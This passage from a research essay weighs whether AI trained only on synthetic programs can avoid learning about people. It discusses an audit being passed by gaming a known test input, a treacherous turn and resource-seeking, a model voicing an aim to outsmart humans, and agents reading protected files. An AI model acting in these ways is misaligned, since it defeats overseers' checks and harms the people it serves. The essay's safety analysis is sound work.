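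Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns from data into two kinds. Universal structure, such as copying and nesting, appears in data of many sorts. Contingent information consists of the facts and symbols of a particular world. If N is the size of the model, and Dᵤ and D꜀ are the amounts of universal and contingent information available to it, they suggest that its prediction error is roughly

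L = E + A/N^α + B/D꜀^β + C/Dᵤ^γ,

where the other letters are constants. Generated programs can increase Dᵤ, but not D꜀. The formula is only a sketch, since the term for contingent information would be infinite for a model that had none. But the distinction is useful here, because nearly everything a safety researcher might want to keep from a model, from the forty-hour week to how reviewers make mistakes, is contingent. Cowsik and colleagues write that facts of this kind have to come from contact with the world they describe.

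### Procedural data before human text

Other recent projects use generated data only as a warm-up before ordinary training on human text or code. They call the data procedural when a simple algorithm, rather than a language model, produces it.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from tasks such as sorting, removing duplicates, matching nested brackets, and tracking a stack of items. Each kind of sequence taught different skills. After training on brackets, small models found a requested item in a long list 98% of the time, up from 10%. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefits, so the benefits came from the order of the symbols rather than from which symbols appeared.

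Sequences like these made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data in larger models, yet the models then needed 55% as much English text to reach the same prediction error. The figure was 67% for code from GitHub and 86% for mathematics problems.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change together according to a fixed local rule. Each grid has 144 cells, and each cell has one of ten states. The rule is a small random neural network that determines a cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. The language model has to infer each grid's rule from how the grid has changed so far.

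They trained models on 164 million tokens of such grids, and then on web text, mathematics or code. These models predicted the human data up to 6% better than models that hadn't trained on the grids, and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. Training on the grids first also helped more than training on human writing first, even when the human writing came to 1.6 billion tokens. Grids with simpler behaviour worked best for code.

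The gains on practical tests were small. The success rate on school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed for each, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the models did slightly better on the first attempt, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Researchers can also choose a generator to suit the human data that the model trains on later. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for the generators that best prepare a model for a particular dataset. A generator selected for Wikipedia text worked about as well on children's stories and Python code as generators selected for those. Generators selected for puzzles about stacking blocks or pushing boxes prepared models for text equally well. The puzzles and the text share no subject matter, so the models probably benefited from general structure, such as nesting and keeping track of changes,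 rather than from anything specific to human writing.

In the projects by Jiang, Lee and their colleagues, about 96% or more of the tokens used to train the larger models came from the ordinary training that followed the generated data. Those models know at least as much about people as others trained on the same text, although the projects' emphasis on generated data sometimes makes them hard to tell apart from human-free training. The results do suggest that some of what a model normally gains from human writing has little to do with its content, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a capable model without human writing.

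### What models trained only on synthetic programs can do

The models that never received human text or code are still very limited. Jin and Rinard's model could write ten-command programs for a robot, and the models in Shin and colleagues' study solved at most a third of a set of beginner exercises. Xu and colleagues' model can run small programs but can't write them. The models that learned from universal machines mainly predict sequences. None of them could write an ordinary application or read a request for one. More specialised systems have done better, such as DeepMind's AlphaDev, which found faster sorting routines by trial and error.

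These models are hard to compare with ones that learned from human code because the tasks and model sizes differ. Jin and Rinard's model scored 92.4%, while the first version of Codex, a general model, solved 28.8% of HumanEval's Python problems with one attempt at each. The Python problems were far harder, since they were described in English and required a full programming language. Jin and Rinard's model was also about a fortieth the size of StarCoderBase, and the self-play models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Their weakness may partly reflect how little computing power anyone has devoted to them.

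The fairest comparisons change only the training data, but they test prediction rather than programming. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that training first on human-written Java prepared a network for Spanish text somewhat better than training first on artificial nested symbols. Lee and colleagues found that training first on human prose helped less than training first on their grids. They didn't test human code in that first stage, and all their models later trained on human data.

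In self-play, error on text and other natural data fell with computing power at rates similar to those for models trained directly on such data. Cowsik and colleagues expect the error to level off at a higher value, however, because self-play doesn't supply the contingent information. None of these projects trained one copy of a model on synthetic programs and another on the same amount of human code, then tested both on the same programming problems. For a fair comparison, the problems would have to be given as examples, since only the second copy would have learned any English.

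The shop's payroll rule could be one of these tasks. At a rate of 20 an hour, 30 hours earn 600, 40 earn 800, 45 earn 1,000 and 50 earn 1,200. A synthetic-only model whose language included multiplication and comparison might find the rule that hours past 40 are paid double, even though its training included nothing about hours or wages. But somebody who knew the contracts would have to choose those examples, and without one above 40 hours, the model would have no basis for including overtime.

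## What human information remains in synthetic tasks

Synthetic tasks may contain no human-written code, but somebody has to write the program that generates them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, especially if the designers adapt the puzzles to problems that people care about. They also think that an AI trained in a virtual world built by an algorithm is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. These claims are compatible if the generator passes only a little human information into the tasks. The amount depends on what the designers put into the generator and whether they delegate any of the work to a model trained on human text.

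### What the designers choose

The toy language for lists had five operations. If its designer picked them from 100 candidates, there were about 75 million possible choices, so the choice carries at most about 26 bits of information. Most of that information would be about which operations are useful for lists, and only indirectly about people.

The programming language behind FlashFill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, contains much more human information. When a user has a column of names starting with "Kim, Ana" and types "Ana Kim" next to that name, FlashFill finds a program that makes this change and runs it on the other rows. Sumit Gulwani, who designed the original language, studied forums where spreadsheet users ask for help and chose operations that would handle their requests. For example, the programs can pick out the text before a comma or find a run of digits.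 A generator could sample random programs in this language without using anyone's spreadsheet, but its tasks would still be full of the separators and groups of characters that matter in names, dates and phone numbers.

People also make choices when they use random programs for a universal machine, though these programs seem much further from office work. Cowsik and colleagues started with a language of eight instructions and added ten shortcuts for patterns, some of which are common in programs that people write in such languages. One shortcut moves a number into the next two cells of memory, which would otherwise take nine instructions.

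Suppose a sampler picks each symbol with equal probability from the eight instructions and an end marker. The chance that the next nine symbols spell out this operation is 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million. The shortcuts bring the number of symbols to 19, so the chance of picking the shortcut for this operation is 1 in 19. This makes the operation about 20 million times as likely to appear at any given point in a program. Still, moving numbers around is useful in almost any computation, so the shortcut carries little information about people in particular.

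Random grammars beat self-play on text and code but lost to it on images, music and speech, so the type of generator matters too. Choosing grammars because human language has a nested structure puts a fact about language into the generator.

Designers also need a way to discard dull tasks. DeepCoder did this automatically by removing programs with redundant steps. When people judge each task instead, every decision can add information about what they find interesting.

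François Chollet, for example, designed the 1,000 tasks in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He left out language, arrows and other things that people have to learn, and listed the knowledge that the tasks still assume about objects, small numbers, basic geometry and goal-directed agents. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) illustrates goal-directed agents with a maze, where the solver should draw the shortest path through instead of a longer one.

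Chollet based this list on a theory of what humans know from birth, and he notes that other primates share much of this knowledge. The assumptions therefore contain less information specific to humans than they might seem to. But the tasks also reflect one person's idea of a good puzzle, and they reflect human ability, since each had been solved by at least one of three test-takers with high IQs.

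Chollet didn't use a generator because he thought one written by a test developer would probably be simple, so a system could solve the whole test by working out how the generator operates. That would be a serious weakness in an intelligence test, but a simple generator is attractive to someone who wants a human-free domain because it can hold little information about people.

People also choose how to train the model and which versions to keep. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward for their program-writing network after trying several at small scale. With that reward, small models needed 5.34 bits to predict each byte of web text, compared with 8 bits for guessing all bytes with equal probability. A similar reward, based on how much the predictor's error actually fell, gave 7.40 bits per byte. Reversing the sign of the chosen reward gave 10.62 bits per byte, which is worse than guessing,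 so a choice that carries only one bit of information determined whether training worked.

The four settings they tuned on web text and DNA also carry a little information. If each had eight possible values, there would be 4,096 combinations, and the final choice would carry at most 12 bits about the data used for checking. Tuning them this way is a mild form of the selection that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, in which engineers keep rejecting designs until one satisfies them.

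### An upper limit on what a generator can pass on

These separate estimates can be replaced by a single limit that covers the whole generator. Let P be some fact about people, G the generator's complete code and settings, R its random numbers and D the tasks it produces. A computer calculates D from G and R, and a calculation can't add information about P that wasn't in its inputs. Therefore

I(P; D) ≤ I(P; G, R).

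The right-hand side splits into two parts:

I(P; G, R) = I(P; G) + I(P; R | G).

If the random numbers are independent of both people and the generator, the second part is zero. The generator also can't carry more information about people than it contains in total. This gives

I(P; D) ≤ I(P; G) ≤ H(G),

where H(G) is the entropy of the generator, or the uncertainty about which generator the designers would write.

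A 10-kilobyte file has 80,000 bits, so H(G) is at most 80,000 bits for files of that size, however likely each possible file is. Even a billion tasks from this generator can't contain more information about people than the file does.

StarCoder's training data came to about 816 gigabytes, or 6.5 trillion raw bits. That is roughly 80 million times the limit for the generator, but both figures are upper bounds, so StarCoder's data didn't necessarily hold 80 million times as much information about people. Much of the code is repetitive, and many of its bits have nothing to do with people, nor do most bits in a typical generator.

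The generator's size also has to include everything it uses, such as a list of first names it reads from another file or any parts of a software library that affect the tasks. A strict count would even include the relevant rules of the programming language, since people designed those too.

The random numbers have to be independent too. If researchers try 1,000 random seeds (the starting values for a random-number generator) and keep the one whose tasks they like best, their choice can add about 10 bits of human information.

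An 80,000-bit file could still hold a lot of dangerous knowledge. English text compresses to roughly one bit per character, so the file could contain about 14,000 words on the weaknesses of the people who will check the system. A generator that only shuffles numbers won't contain such information, but the size limit alone can't rule it out.

Whether a small leak of information is harmless depends on which facts it reveals. Suppose engineers plan to audit a program by testing it on one input out of 1,024. Ten bits are enough to identify that input, and a system that knew it could pass the audit by giving the right answer there and wrong answers everywhere else.

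Training data that can carry only a little information about people can still produce a very capable model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games without any human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting models are large and play better than any human. By the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have worked everything out from the rules.

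Real learners have limited computing power, so they gain a lot from the results of a long computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that such a learner can extract from data. This is encouraging for STEM AI, because more computation could make a system much better at its tasks without adding information about people to its training data.

### When a language model makes the tasks

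The limit is useful only when the generator is small. If a pretrained language model helps make the tasks, its weights become part of the generator. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, 1.4 million times as many as the 10-kilobyte file. The limit still holds, but it no longer rules out much, and the model learned those weights largely from human text.

A language model can pass human information into synthetic tasks even if it doesn't write them. Suppose a small generator produces a million random tasks and a language model keeps the ones it rates as interesting. Each decision carries up to one bit about the model's preferences, so the selection can carry up to a million bits. If the language model instead grades the learner's answers, its judgements reach the learner through the grades, even if they don't affect the tasks.

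The learner may also have been pretrained on human data. It would then contain information about people before training on any synthetic task, and restricting the tasks could not change that.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model invents programming tasks and learns to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that Python produces. Depending on the task, the model must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

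The researchers supplied only one program to start the process, which returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Python runs each proposed program and checks the answers, so no person or language model has to grade them. In this narrow sense, the training used no outside task data. But the researchers started from existing general models, Qwen2.5 and Llama.

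The model earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If it solves a fraction s of its attempts at a task, the reward for having proposed that task is

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves half the time earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderately difficult tasks, although the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Either way, the best tasks depend on what the model can already do, and it first learned to program from human data.

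This earlier training appears to have mattered a great deal. The 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen2.5-Coder raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, one trained on thousands of human-selected problems. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2, while a version built on Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2.

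In another experiment, on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers trained the model only to solve tasks, without rewarding it for inventing good ones. Its average score was just 1.4 points lower than with the full method, so the pretrained model was apparently already good enough at inventing tasks.

Human knowledge also appears in what the model wrote. One of its tasks calculated a triangle's area with Heron's formula, which it is very unlikely to have learned from a program that only returns its input. When the model wrote programs to fit examples, it often added comments outlining a plan, even though the researchers had removed comments from the programs used to start the training. It also wrote plain-language descriptions for some tasks, with no restrictions on their content.

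In a more worrying piece of reasoning, the Llama version stated an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight. One passage is poor evidence that the model had such a goal. But its idea of humans clearly came from its earlier training, because the program that started the process contained nothing about humans.

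Later systems also use "zero data" to mean no outside task data. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that work with images. One model invents a scene and questions about it, another writes code to draw the scene, and a third answers the questions. All three start from the same pretrained model. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for spatial reasoning, with a fixed program that computes the geometry. That program allows answers to be checked without a language model, but the models that invent and solve the tasks still start with whatever they learned from people.

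Other systems also use models to check answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero, in which a model proposes questions and learns from internal signals about its answers instead of an outside check. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns alongside the models that set and solve the problems. If that judge started as a general model, its verdicts could transmit human preferences even when the questions had nothing to do with people.

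A pretrained generator can add human information and also limit what a system learns. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) notes that what the generator has already learned can restrict the variety of its tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* brings back a small amount of human supervision, partly to stop the tasks from becoming too similar. This may well produce a better model, but it moves the training further from a human-free domain.

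The self-play system of Cowsik and colleagues is different because both of its networks started from random weights. The network that writes programs changes during training, but every change comes from the system's code and random numbers. The whole process therefore counts as one large generator, so the upper limit applies to it, with a small allowance for the settings tuned on human text. They mention only one earlier self-play system that didn't use a pretrained language model, which Poesia and colleagues built for formal mathematics. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could start from a trained model. That might make the method more practical, but it would remove the main reason to consider it human-free.

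### Knowing a task without knowing a mind

A generator's output can contain some information about people without teaching a model anything about minds. A model can work out the shop's overtime rule from numbers alone without representing that people work or get tired, and it can learn to split text at commas without representing that the pieces are people's names.

ARC's mazes are a harder case because people naturally think of a traveller trying to reach the exit, though a program can find the shortest path without representing one. It can mark every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. Chollet acknowledges in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that ARC may not strictly require assuming goal-directed agents, though he expects the assumption to help.

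People's explanations of the same tasks contain more information about minds. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, asked people to describe ARC tasks in words. Other people then had to draw the correct answer from a description, without seeing the original examples. For 354 of the 400 tasks (88%), at least one description worked.

The successful descriptions contained much more than instructions. People explained which ideas would be relevant about as often as they stated a step, and they gave the reader ways to check the result about as often too. They also repeated instructions in different words. These additions make sense if the writer expects the reader to misunderstand something. A model trained on the descriptions could learn how people anticipate each other's mistakes, which would be much harder to learn from the coloured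 grids.

Acquaviva and colleagues then designed a programming language for ARC, loosely based on the concepts in these descriptions. A generator could use such a language to make endless new tasks without any English, and so without the explanations written for a human reader. The language's operations would still reflect how people divide up the puzzles.

A model trained on tasks from a single generator also gains little from learning an author variable, such as a programmer's skill, because all the tasks have the same designers. The model benefits from learning the generator's patterns, such as the frequency of nested loops, but it can do this without representing the people who chose them.

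Those habits can still weaken an audit. If engineers test a system with the generator they used to train it, the tests will resemble its training tasks. The system could do well on those tests and badly on other kinds of tasks, as the Karel models did when researchers changed the distribution of tasks. The engineers should therefore test it on tasks from a different generator, preferably one that other people designed.

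A model might also learn about minds from data with almost no information about people. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching cells on and off produce patterns that move and interact. A learner with limited computing power can make better predictions by recognising these patterns, even though the patterns aren't part of the rules. If the patterns in another generated world competed with or chased each other, the same limit on computing power could lead a learner to represent them as agents with goals.

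This possibility concerned Garrabrant in the 2021 conversation that Bensinger published. He was unsure whether a system could do anything extremely powerful without thinking about agents. If it couldn't, he said, many plans for avoiding dangerous kinds of thinking would fail. The upper limit on information about people wouldn't help, because the system would have worked out how agents behave in general without any facts about humans.

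### Learning about people after training

The limit also applies only to what a system learns from its training tasks. Once people use the system, their requests and corrections can give it new information. Even if engineers only tell it whether each answer passed, 1,000 verdicts could carry up to 1,000 bits about how they judge its work.

Shah raised a more serious version of this problem in the same conversation. He thought STEM AI might be the safer approach for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. An AI has to model people to carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it can successfully act against them. An AI that knew nothing about people would probably fail.

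But Shah was much more afraid of a STEM AI with unlimited intelligence. If it had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could then learn about them very quickly and turn against them. With a system that had learned to reason under human guidance, developers could at least hope they had given it the right aims.

Garrabrant replied that he didn't "want us to do this forever". He suggested using such systems perhaps to invent brain-scanning technology that people could then use in a safer approach to AI. Shah agreed that nobody needed to build the most intelligent system physically possible. Garrabrant added that people wouldn't want to, because human values have to shape the future at some point and a system with no information about people can't supply them.

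Both accepted that this would postpone part of the problem, and Shah said he was fine with that. The plan still depends on developers stopping in time. They would have to judge when a system had become capable enough to learn about people quickly, and they couldn't determine that by measuring the human information in its training tasks.

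## Whether useful programming requires a model of the user

A system trained only on synthetic tasks is useful only if people can tell it what they want. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to get a better future out of a system that can prove theorems or build things atom by atom but doesn't model people. Rohin Shah made a broader version of this objection in a comment on their essay.

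### Shah's objection and the replies

Shah started from the very large number of things an AI system could do. Developers have to select the behaviour they want, and each bit of information halves the options. Picking one of the 22 programs in the toy language for lists takes about 4.5 bits, and picking a good payroll system takes far more. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such a system understands people well, even if nobody deliberately built a model of humans into it. A system without that information would be limited, like an old rule-based voice assistant compared with the AI companion in the film *Her*.

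Some safety methods, such as penalising a system for large side effects, seem to avoid the problem. Shah replied that a preference for small side effects supplies only a few bits of information. It may make a system safer, but it doesn't specify what the system should do.

He thought developers could probably build AI without human models, but doubted that they would hold back from building more useful systems in the meantime. Holding back might take very strong international coordination, or a single developer so far ahead that it could use its system to change the world's course. But that system would have to help carry out a plan without considering how society would react, so people would have to come up with the plan themselves.

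Another commenter doubted that anything practical, with the possible exception of quantum field theory, could be free of human models, because the concepts people use to describe the world already reflect what matters to them. Rob Bensinger replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not every trace of humanity. He said that if a definition of "human-independent" allows only fundamental physics, developers should drop it and return to their reasons for caution. The commenter answered that if developers reduced the total amount of human modelling, what remained might be implicit and hard to understand. Bensinger agreed that such trade-offs are the central difficulty.

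Bensinger's reply weakens Shah's objection, because information about desired behaviour can be harmless. The instruction "Put these numbers in ascending order" specifies almost exactly what someone wants but reveals almost nothing about how to manipulate that person. How much the reply weakens the objection depends on how much of programming resembles sorting.

### Removing duplicate customers

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a program to "remove duplicate customers from this list":

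| | Name | Email | Address | Wants adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Kim | ana@mail.example | 14 Oak Street | Yes |
| 2 | ana kim | Ana@mail.example | 14 Oak St | No |
| 3 | Joe Kim | ana@mail.example | 14 Oak Street | Yes |
| 4 | Lee Park | (blank) | 3 Mill Lane | No |
| 5 | Sam Roy | (blank) | 9 High Road | Yes |

A program that compares whole records removes nobody, because no two rows are identical. One that compares email addresses character by character removes Joe, who shares Ana's address, and Sam, whose address is blank like Lee's. It keeps both of Ana's records, because one address has a capital letter. Python runs both programs without errors, but the manager probably wanted neither result.

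The programmer has to make at least these decisions:

| Decision | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Change the list itself or produce a new one? | Programming convention, or the shop's other code |
| What order should the result be in? | Programming convention, or the shop's other code |
| Do capitals and "St" for "Street" matter? | How people write names and addresses |
| Does a shared email mean the same person? | Whether families share accounts |
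| Do a shared name and address mean the same person? | Whether parents and children share names |
| Do two blanks match? | Why customers leave boxes empty |
| Which record should survive? | What the shop uses the list for |
| Does Ana want adverts? | What customers would mind, and the law |
| Delete the extra records or just hide them? | How much harm a mistake would do |

Only the first two decisions can be made with almost no knowledge of people. The manager could supply the knowledge needed for the others by answering questions, but someone has to think of the questions. A system that had never learned that couples share email addresses would have little reason to ask about it. It could ask about every conceivable choice, but few managers would read all the questions.

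### How often models ask

Researchers have tested how coding systems handle such gaps, but only with general models. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems and let models ask questions before writing code. Problems needed about 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, many about the wrong things. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the problems when they were complete and 41.1% when it had to find the gaps itself.

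The main gap in the request about customers is a missing rule for comparing two items. The models were worse at noticing this kind of gap than a missing unit of measurement, and even the best model asked the right question about comparison rules only 12.5% of the time.

Some models ask for help much more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, on office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A model that doesn't ask may still have noticed the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used general questions instead of code, found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity otherwise.

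Asking can make a large difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A language model that knew the full requirements played the client. Two models tried the jobs under three conditions, and completed this share of them:

| Model | No contact with client | After asking questions | Full requirements |
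|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid the gaps more deeply, so that an agent would find them only while working. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the software tasks at least once in three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 9.4%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. The researchers had kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, so ordinary work should produce smaller drops. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding useful ones, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to another.

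The most worrying failures involve actions that people don't think to forbid. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on several versions of 48 tasks. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with no stated goal. When the instructions omitted only the restrictions, such as a ban on reading protected files, agents still finished the job in 77.5% of runs, but broke at least one restriction in every finished run. The test is harsh because nobody had told the agents the rules, but a cautious employee might have asked before opening protected files, and the agents rarely asked first.

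Newer models still have trouble with vague requests. For *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), senior engineers wrote 60 realistic, underspecified tasks, each built around a point where a leading model had failed. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, passing 52.2% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed about a third.

Some of these failures may be the fault of the people who wrote the tasks. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had underspecified instructions, although the benchmark's authors had written and reviewed them. In one task, all 30 attempts examined followed the same unintended reading of a requirement and failed.

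These results support part of Shah's objection. Information about what the client wanted raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 6% to 75%, and *RealSWE* (2026) advises users who request a new feature to say why they want it, which is also information about people. But the client's information came with the task, and a system couldn't have learned how one racing team defines a quick pit stop by reading about people in general. The models tested had already learned a lot about people and still often guessed what the client wanted, so having a model of people doesn't guarantee that a system will ask. The experiments also don't show how a system without a model of people would perform, because it couldn't have read the requests.

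### AlphaDev

When people can state the whole goal formally, the solver needs no further information from them. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that searched for faster ways to sort short lists. AlphaDev wrote assembly code, in which each instruction makes the processor do one small thing, such as copying a number or comparing two.

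DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game. At each turn, AlphaDev received the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on a set of inputs. It then added one instruction. The reward depended on whether the program sorted the inputs correctly and on how short or fast it was. As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggested promising moves and a search explored where they led.

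AlphaDev found a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers, one instruction shorter than the human version DeepMind compared it with. Its program for five numbers used 42 instructions instead of 46. One saving came from a step where the standard method calculates the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so calculating the smaller of A and B is enough. Engineers translated the new routines into C++ and added them to a widely used library, where they made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

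AlphaDev learned without human text or code. People contributed information only through the design, by choosing the goal, the available instructions and some rules that excluded pointless moves. They contributed slightly more information in a second task, decoding numbers stored in a Google data format. Correctness was tested on 80 inputs that covered common uses, so the reward reflected what people usually do with the format. AlphaDev's routine decoded single values about three times as fast as the human one.

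People can make mistakes even about a goal as clear as sorting. DeepMind claimed that an exhaustive search had proved that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) published a 14-instruction program that does, and a 15-instruction one without loops or other jumps. He also wrote a simple C++ version that ran faster than AlphaDev's. DeepMind's search had probably covered only the instructions available to AlphaDev, but its claim covered every program.

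A goal this precise may not even require a system that learns. Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, used a systematic search with hand-designed shortcuts and no training on human text or anything else. They report that it found sorting routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev did, on an ordinary laptop. But the difficulty grows quickly with program length, and Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, acknowledge that working in assembly has limits as programs get longer.

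### Programs that come with proofs

Three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so tests can cover every ordering. Most software needs a proof instead, which languages such as Dafny can check automatically.

Passing a formal check may show very little about a program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7, a general model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the model's programs for the HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a condition defined in the specification, though a few others stated a condition directly, which can be just as good. The earlier method's example prompt contained no statements of what the result should be, so these figures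 reflect the method more than the model's ability.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which also uses Opus 4.7, rejects any program whose stated guarantees don't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the programs it accepted on one set of problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% on a harder set. If the tests and the software tools were sound, the specifications must have omitted something the problems required.

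On the harder set, only 7.8% of the system's attempts succeeded from start to finish. Earlier published figures were 5.5% for GPT-5.5, another general model, and 1.9% for Opus 4.7 with one attempt per problem, though the procedures differed too much for a fair comparison. Both models are now behind the best ones, so current rates are probably higher. Models could improve faster at writing proofs than at writing specifications, because a computer can reject a bad proof but can't detect a requirement the user forgot to mention.

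People also supply most of the goals in this research. *P³* (2026) compares benchmarks whose tasks came from hand-picked problems, classical algorithms or real GitHub projects. A solver trained without human text could in principle attempt the tasks that come with a formal specification, but the systems described here that write verified programs all rely on general models.

### Letting someone else write the specification

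According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a system without human models needs either people or another such system to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't depend on people. They don't see how to automate this step without modelling people. A developer could therefore have people write the specification, or relax the ban on human models for this step and let a general model write it. A solver trained only on synthetic tasks would then do the programming.

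This division of labour works best when a goal is easy to state and hard to reach, as in sorting, many problems in mathematics, and making existing programs faster. The solver saves hardly any work on the list of customers, because once the manager has answered the nine questions, a competent programmer needs to write perhaps twenty lines of code. Large business systems contain both kinds of problem, so a solver without human models could help with their sorting and scheduling while people did the rest.

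Small mistakes in a specification also add up. If a job involves 20 decisions and the writer gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time. A solver that knows about people might notice that a rule would delete Joe and ask whether the manager meant it, while a solver without that knowledge will delete him and can prove that it followed the rule.

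The human information removed from the solver's training reappears in the specifications. For example, a rule that two records may share an email address without being the same customer contains information about families, though the solver could follow it without knowing what an email address is. Developers can limit what the solver learns about people by replacing meaningful names and wiping its memory after each job. If they instead train it on thousands of past specifications, those specifications become another corpus about people.

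When a general model writes the specifications, the model of the user is in the specification writer, and the specifications need auditing. The general model could write a specification that looks complete to its reviewers but omits a rule they tend to overlook. Reviewers still benefit if the specification is much shorter than the program, because they can concentrate on the specification and let a proof checker verify that the program satisfies it. A payroll specification, however, might be nearly as long as the program.

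Keeping information about people out of the solver's training also removes a safeguard. Suppose a specification for the payroll program rounds everyone's wages down and sends the difference to a particular account. A solver trained on information about wages could flag this, but one trained only on synthetic tasks would treat it as ordinary subtraction and write the program. Someone who understands people therefore has to check each specification before the solver receives it. A general model with a harmful goal could also use the solver to achieve it.
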